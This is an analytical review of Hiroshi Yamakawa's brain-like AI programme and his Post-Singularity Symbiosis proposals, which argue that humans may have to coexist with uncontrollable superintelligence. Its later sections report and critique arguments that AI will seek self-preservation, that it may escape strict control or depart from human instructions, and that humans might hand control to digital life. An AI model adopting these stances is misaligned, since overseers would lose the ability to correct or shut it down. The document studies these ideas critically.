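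The weaker claim, that the brain is a useful guide, still holds. Yamakawa never said the brain was the only route, and his 2021 paper called OpenAI's language-model results remarkable. Children learn to speak and handle objects from far less data than current models use, so engineers may still have something to learn from the brain. Robotics is a natural place to apply such lessons. Akira Taniguchi notes that general-purpose robot models also need large amounts of data and computing power, and that very few refer to the whole brain.

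However, the navigation result does not show whether WBAI's wiring diagrams capture what makes the brain efficient. The relevant test would be whether a program based on a BRA learned from less data than a conventional program with similar abilities.

The two approaches may also merge. Akira Taniguchi wants to update the robot modules with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He also asks how a language model would map onto a BRA, and whether it corresponds only to the brain's language areas. Using a language model for a large part of the neocortex could save WBAI years of work. But one large network would replace many separate circuits, so the program would lose much of the detailed match with anatomy that the method is supposed to provide.

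### The case that brain-likeness brings safety

If general-purpose models reach AGI first, safety may be the best remaining reason to build a brain-like system. Yamakawa thought in 2017 that such a system would share human values more easily, and that people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with even if it became superintelligent. His 2021 paper adds that knowledge of human cognitive impairments might help developers deal with problematic behaviour in brain-inspired AI.

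Yamakawa (2024), in *[Call for Participants] 1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, went further and claimed "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility" for systems with brain-like architectures. These are separate claims, since people could fully understand a system that had harmful goals.

A program that follows a BRA should be easier to interpret because each module has a stated job and each signal between modules has a stated meaning. An observer of the basal ganglia program, for example, could look up the value it gave to each action and the error that changed that value. With an ordinary language model, researchers have to work out what the parts do after training.

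Human compatibility is harder to establish. It requires that human values come from the brain's architecture, or at least that a system with this architecture acquires them more easily. None of the robot experiments tested this. They were about finding locations, using objects and learning words.

Yamakawa has since treated safety more as an open research problem. He and Akira Taniguchi organised a special session at ICONIP 2025 called "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI". Yamakawa and Taniguchi, in *[CFP] Invitation to Submit*, asked for papers on subjects including transparency. Others are also interested in using neuroscience to make AI safer. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends both a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, and an article on mapping the brain for alignment. This interest is not evidence that WBAI's architecture would be safe.

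### Objections and possible replies

People deceive each other and seek power, so a faithful copy of human psychology might do the same. The people holding bombs in Yamakawa's 2017 comparison are also human. A superintelligence with ordinary human faults could be worse than a person with the same faults, because nobody would be strong enough to restrain it.

WBAI could reply that people have long experience of recognising human faults such as jealousy or ambition, and might miss the warning signs in a mind that worked differently. This argument extends Yamakawa's point about communication, though he does not make it himself. It is less reassuring for a system that can hide its intentions better than any person.

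Another objection is that values may depend more on reward and experience than on wiring. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops this point in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He separates the parts of the brain that learn, such as the cortex, from the parts that supply innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. A developer could copy the learning parts but reward them for something different, such as making money, and the resulting system might think somewhat like a person without caring about people.

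WBAI wants to model the whole brain, including the drives, and it already has data on the amygdala and the lateral habenula. But because it fills gaps with data from other mammals, its anatomy is least human in many of the regions that matter most for drives. Even perfect human anatomy would leave out upbringing. Akira Taniguchi asks whether a model of the human brain is enough for human-like intelligence, or whether engineers also need to imitate the body. Such a model may also not be enough for human-like values.

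The problem with the interpretability claim is that a module with a clear label can still be opaque inside. The HCD specifies what the module should compute, but a trained network may produce the right outputs in an unexpected way. It might also send information that the connection's label does not cover.

WBAI's fidelity tests could help check whether modules are labeled correctly, especially simulated lesions, which would test cause and effect. If developers disabled the module labeled as learning fear and the program still learned to avoid danger as before, they would know that the label was wrong or that other modules had taken over the function. Using lesions to check labels for safety extends Yamakawa's idea.

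These tests would not show that a system was honest or had good goals. None of the four fidelity measures covers values, and a program could match brain activity in a maze without showing how it would use real power. A system that closely matched a human brain could also have the human ability to lie.

Finally, a successful method would bring AGI sooner, which is the stated aim of the 2021 paper. Yamakawa expected in 2017 that the first human-level AGI could quickly produce large numbers of AI researchers working around the clock. Faster progress would leave less time to solve the safety problems, and publishing the designs openly would make it harder for anyone to slow down.

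The success of general-purpose models makes this less of a worry, because WBAI is unlikely to be leading AI development. But it also reduces the possible benefit. For brain-like AI to make the world much safer, the leading developers would have to adopt it, and they have little reason to while their own methods work better.

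## Yamakawa's case for living with AI that people cannot control

In his later writing on safety, Yamakawa assumes that people may be unable to control AI that far exceeds them in nearly every field, and looks for ways they could survive and do well alongside it. This work does not depend on the first superintelligence being brain-like.

### How his views changed after 2017

In 2017 Yamakawa worried about people at least as much as about AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that inventors usually develop defences in response to new weapons, so there will inevitably be periods when people can destroy humanity and nobody can stop them. He compared the situation to a small room full of bombs, where ten people could watch and trust each other but ten billion could not. He thought AI would add to the danger by speeding up technology in general.

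Yamakawa still expected people to be loosely in charge. His desirable future was "an ecosystem of shared intelligent agents" (EcSIA), in which a superintelligence would support augmented humans and public AIs. Nobody would understand the whole ecosystem, but people could control its basic direction and would need to share its wealth fairly.

He also gave what he called a very personal view, that "surviving intelligence" is worth preserving. If humanity lived alongside intelligent extraterrestrials, he said, people would begin to care about the aliens' survival too. The survival of intelligence might then become more important than the survival of humanity.

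Six years later, Yamakawa took this idea much further. In *Life revolution scenario*, he and Matsuo proposed that humans hand over control of technology to a society of digital life forms, meaning AI agents that can maintain and reproduce themselves. They argued that living things on Earth copy themselves exponentially and so compete for limited resources, which threatens all life once the competitors have weapons that can destroy the biosphere. They also argued that humans are unlikely to stay in charge of technology when they are no longer the most intelligent beings using it. They therefore recommended that humanity retire voluntarily and raise digital life "with parental love" as its successor.

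Yamakawa and Matsuo assume that the goal common to all life is the "survival of information". They accept that their reasoning does not establish this, and they adopt the assumption partly because they see no promising alternative. The goal is very permissive, since humanity could meet it by leaving behind a digital likeness of itself. They concede that they have not dispelled the discomfort people may feel about this ending.

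Yamakawa later withdrew the paper from a journal and reworked its first half for a conference on robot ethics. The new version, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024), dropped the call for humans to retire and stressed that a stable digital society could support human society. But he had also given up the idea that people could steer such a society, calling human management of it "fundamentally unfeasible" because of its scale and complexity. He expected superintelligence within a decade.

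### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

In June 2024 Yamakawa proposed a research field for this situation, Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS). Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, bases it on three premises:

1. Superintelligence beyond human control is very likely to arrive, because the technology is advancing and it is hard to stop.
2. A superintelligence that lasts will be motivated to preserve itself, both its software and the hardware that runs it.
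3. People should keep their current values as far as the first two premises allow.

Yamakawa accepts that the first premise could be wrong. Superintelligence might take more than a century, humanity might decide to stop, or somebody might find a revolutionary way to control it. The research might then go unused. PSS is therefore a kind of insurance, which can be worth having even for someone who thinks control will probably work.

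The research has three areas. The first, analysing superintelligence, includes simulating many interacting agents to study how its values might develop. Researchers would also study what humans are worth to it. For example, the Go program AlphaGo learned from records of human games early in its training. Yamakawa suggests estimating the point at which a superintelligence would no longer need humans.

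The second area is guiding superintelligence to affect people in desirable ways. This includes encouraging altruism, managing the period before it becomes stable, and finding ways to communicate and negotiate with it. Yamakawa suggests that a highly interpretable AI, such as one modelled on the human brain, could act as an interpreter between people and superintelligence. This gives WBAI's work a possible use even if another approach succeeds. However, an interpreter that people understand well could still misunderstand the superintelligence or pass on its lies. Yamakawa says researchers need to examine whether it could convey a superintelligence's intentions accurately.

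The third area, strengthening humanity, includes finding a purpose in life without traditional work, decentralising society so that a single failure does less damage, and settling in space. Yamakawa admits that moving into space might not help if a superintelligence actively wanted to harm people.

The guidance agenda also includes threats. Humanity might build switches for a global electromagnetic-pulse attack, which would disable electronics, or pretend to have various kill switches. Yamakawa warns that such measures "could destroy the trust between humanity and superintelligence". Deterrence and cooperation can coexist, as they do between some countries. But a bluff would have to fool a system that is far more intelligent than humans and could read the published proposal.

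*Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) later added the well-being of AI itself to the field's aims. Yoshinori Okamoto then announced a first PSS workshop for 3 March 2025 at AAAI-25, a major AI conference in Pennsylvania.

### Why a superintelligence might be benevolent

PSS would have little to offer if every uncontrolled superintelligence were indifferent to people. Yamakawa gives several reasons to hope otherwise.

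In his work on digital life, Yamakawa argues that AIs might live in peace with each other. Unlike an animal, a digital agent can save its state, go dormant and resume later, so it has less reason to fight to stay alive. Digital agents could also communicate more reliably, which would reduce suspicion. Each would derive its goals from a goal common to the whole society, tell the others what its goals are, and monitor theirs. An agent convinced that all the others had acceptable goals would have no need to attack first.

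Yamakawa has described how a well-designed digital society could be peaceful, but this depends on its agents having a common goal and being able to verify each other's intentions. Rival companies and countries might build AIs that have neither. Software is also very easy to copy, so digital agents could multiply exponentially and compete for computing power unless something restrained them. Yamakawa has not shown that the AIs people actually build would form a peaceful society.

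Peace among AIs would not necessarily extend to humans. Yamakawa and Matsuo compare humanity's future position to that of animals and plants today, which people protect if they are useful or harmless, or for the sake of biodiversity. Humans would be useful to digital life until it could reproduce human intelligence and build better bodies. After that, only humans would benefit from the relationship, and there would be "no guarantee" that digital life kept any friendly values it started with. Yamakawa and Matsuo hope that "digital sapiences", digital agents modelled on human culture, bodies and brains, could speak for humanity at machine speed, but they do not know whether these would be ready in time.

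Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, considers a stronger kind of benevolence, concern for all sentient beings whether or not they are useful. He suggests that a superintelligence might develop this altruism because it helps the AI survive in a society, or might arrive at it by exploring values for itself. The first route requires a society in which selfish behaviour puts an agent at a disadvantage, and a single dominant AI would not face that pressure. The second works only if the search for values leads towards concern for others.

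The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, challenges the hope that AI will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. If so, greater intelligence does not guarantee greater kindness. For example, a system whose only goal was to make paper clips would judge any new value by whether adopting it led to more paper clips.

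The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Yamakawa accepts that altruism may not appear by itself, and wants to make it more likely. In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics* (2024), Yamakawa and Hayashi call this "superintelligent ethics induction". Orthogonality does not rule this out, but it means they need to show what would push an AI's values toward altruism.

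Instrumental convergence is a bigger problem for Yamakawa because he relies on it. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. He argues that an AI will probably become more concerned with its own survival over time, even if developers give it goals that benefit humanity. The thesis does not imply this on its own, since an agent that seeks to survive in order to achieve a goal has good reason to keep that goal.

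If Yamakawa is right that goals drift towards survival, benevolent values could drift too, even those an AI developed for itself. If he is wrong, good initial goals might last, and alignment is more promising than he suggests. He needs to explain why values that emerge from interaction would be more stable than values that people train into a system. Other AIs might keep enforcing the emergent values, but they would then need a reason to care about people.

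Yamakawa states this hope most explicitly in the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, which holds that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he adopts the hypothesis because human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible. This is a reason to act as if the hypothesis might be true, but not evidence that it is. The argument is also overstated, because efforts to halt development or keep control could still succeed, as he accepted in 2024.

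A fuller text, *Proposing Human Survival Strategy Based on the NAIA Vision*, calls the hypothesis "not proven" and leaves its conditions, which would involve the AI's environment, initial design and algorithms, for future research. The text also warns that humanity could die out before any convergence happens. At first, an AI has a selfish reason to protect people, because they maintain its hardware. If its chance of staying in operation were 99% with human help and 80% without it, turning against people would lower that chance by 19 percentage points. Once robots raised the chance without human help to 99%, this reason would disappear, and people would depend on whatever ethics the AI had developed by then.

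For this transition Yamakawa recommends moderate alignment combined with monitoring, because very strict control could give an AI a reason to escape and very loose control could let dangerous AIs multiply. Some rules, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would stay fixed while the AI's higher-level ethics developed more freely. An auditing system would adjust each AI's permissions according to its behaviour. He also proposes an international organisation, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA). AIs would advise on its decisions and trust it more than any other human organisation. These proposals had not yet been developed into a working system.

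### The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto

Yamakawa took the idea to a wider public on 13 June 2025 with a manifesto that people could sign. Its claim is that humanity's best route to a sustainable future is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to "live in symbiosis and flourish together", protecting each other's well-being and preventing catastrophes. The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), presents this as an alternative to a global trend towards one-sided control of advanced AI. It proposes five kinds of activity:

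- encouraging the most advanced AIs to develop ethics that respect the well-being of diverse intelligences
- building good relationships with those AIs
- using them as an "immune system" that keeps society safe
- helping people adapt as ethics and values change
- reducing human conflicts that could harm advanced AIs

The nine early signatories included Shun'ichi Amari, known for his work on information geometry; Roman Yampolskiy, an American AI safety researcher; and Tadahiro Taniguchi, who led work on the whole-brain probabilistic model. A manga artist and a science fiction writer also signed.

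Yamakawa presents the manifesto as a Japanese contribution that draws on a tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. He had made a similar point in 2017, citing cartoon robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon and the belief that spirits (*kami*) live in all things. He offers no survey or other systematic evidence for this interpretation of Japanese culture. In his PSS proposal, he warned that being Japanese would influence his ideas and could bias them, and said that the field should not depend on any one culture.

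Similar ideas have appeared elsewhere. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), published two months before the manifesto, argues that humans and superintelligence should adapt their values together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, write that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that people will have to learn to govern and live with. Even if Japanese people are unusually willing to accept AI as a companion, their willingness is little evidence of how a superintelligence would treat them.

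Support grew slowly, and it is unclear how many people have signed. In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa wrote of "voices of hesitation" about signing, and he started a series of public discussions to address them. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, participants in the first discussion, on 15 July 2025, offered four explanations for the hesitation. Some people expect AI to overtake humans so quickly that symbiosis seems unrealistic. Christian cultures may find equality with AI hard to accept, employees of AI companies may not feel free to sign, and people may instinctively fear a more intelligent being.

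Most of these explain why someone might resist a good idea, but the worry about speed is a reason to doubt the idea itself. A very fast takeover would leave no time to build trust or institutions while AIs still needed people.

### Whether coexistence already requires alignment

A reader raised the main objection in the comments under *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. The reader argued that people would have to solve the alignment or control problem before they could coexist as equals with a superintelligence, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic.

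Another commenter replied that the manifesto implies more spending on alignment and control, as well as preparation in case they fail. A superintelligence might be only partly aligned, and people could then still try to preserve some kind of worthwhile life alongside it. This is a good defence of PSS as insurance, though the value of that insurance depends on how likely partial alignment is and whether anything people do beforehand would improve the outcome.

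It is less convincing as a defence of replacing control with symbiosis. By December 2025, Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025) were calling in *Emergent Machine Ethics* for AI safety research to move from a "Control Paradigm" to a "Symbiosis Paradigm". They described continued control of superintelligence as infeasible. Yet they would still use existing alignment methods, such as learning from human examples, to give AIs initial values as a foundation for ethics that the AIs then develop themselves. The plan therefore needs alignment to work at least reasonably well at the start, which is much of what the objector said.

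The announcement advocates "equal coexistence with AI", although the defender says that coexistence need not be equal and that Yamakawa accepts a very powerful superintelligence would gain little from humans. When someone at the first discussion asked what humans could offer, Yamakawa said AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over long periods. But a superintelligence could perhaps learn this once, from records, and then need nothing more from humans. At the same event, Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher and early signatory, argued more modestly that symbiosis is possible even if AI remains a tool, like the shogi programs that professional players now use to improve. That is easier to believe, but players can switch those programs off, so the example doesn't show that people could live with AI they cannot control.

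### AIs that restrain other AIs

The second discussion, on 22 July 2025, was about the proposed immune system, in which AIs would detect harmful activity by other AIs and quickly isolate them or shut them down. One concern was that bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent faster than people can respond. According to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the panel wanted ethical judgement as well as simple reflexes, such as detecting abnormal use of computing resources and shutting a system down within 10 seconds.

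Kazuya Saginawa, head of the data science company bitgrit, asked who would decide what counted as deviant in a society with diverse beliefs. Yamakawa answered that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. His answer leaves the hardest cases open, because someone must still decide which values the rules will exclude.

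Yusuke Hayashi presented theoretical work with Koichi Takahashi in which an ideally intelligent AI tries to maximise its "empowerment", the range of actions open to it. Hayashi said this would lead the AI to depart from human instructions. The result supports Yamakawa's doubts about control, but it also gives reason to doubt that the AIs in the immune system would stay loyal. Hayashi also proposed using "cognitive warfare" to influence the beliefs of groups of AIs, which would be as hard to reconcile with mutual trust as fake kill switches.

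Emergent Machine Ethics, the subject of the third discussion in August, is the attempt to explain how AIs could come to restrain each other reliably. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues plan to use game theory to find conditions under which cooperative ethics is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a few agents behaving differently cannot displace. Let E(A, B) be the payoff to an agent using strategy A when it meets one using B. Cooperation (C) is stable against exploitation (D) if:

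E(C, C) > E(D, C)

Suppose two agents who cooperate get 3 points each, while an agent who exploits a cooperator gets 5. Exploiters will spread, because 5 is more than 3. If other agents detect the exploitation and impose a penalty of 4, the exploiter is left with 1 and cooperation is stable. The researchers propose a system in which AIs and humans evaluate each other's behaviour, which could detect exploitation.

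The penalty protects people only if the agents are willing and able to impose it when the victim is human. AIs could cooperate stably with one another and still leave humans out. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues accept that convergence on ethics that includes people is "not inevitable" and describe it as a hope. They had not yet worked out the conditions mathematically or tested them in large simulations.

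The work has at least attracted researchers from outside Yamakawa's circle. He moderated a panel on it at Hokkaido University on 1 August 2025, and a fourth public discussion followed in December. On 26 January 2026, he and others held a workshop at AAAI in Singapore. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) believed it was the first international workshop to connect emergent machine ethics with formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check a system's behaviour.

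ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter now organises these activities. Its council includes specialists in law, philosophy, neuroscience and robotics. When the chapter opened, Yamakawa wrote that it had not yet formulated its mission. The chapter relaunched its website in March 2026, but its activities for the rest of that year are unclear.
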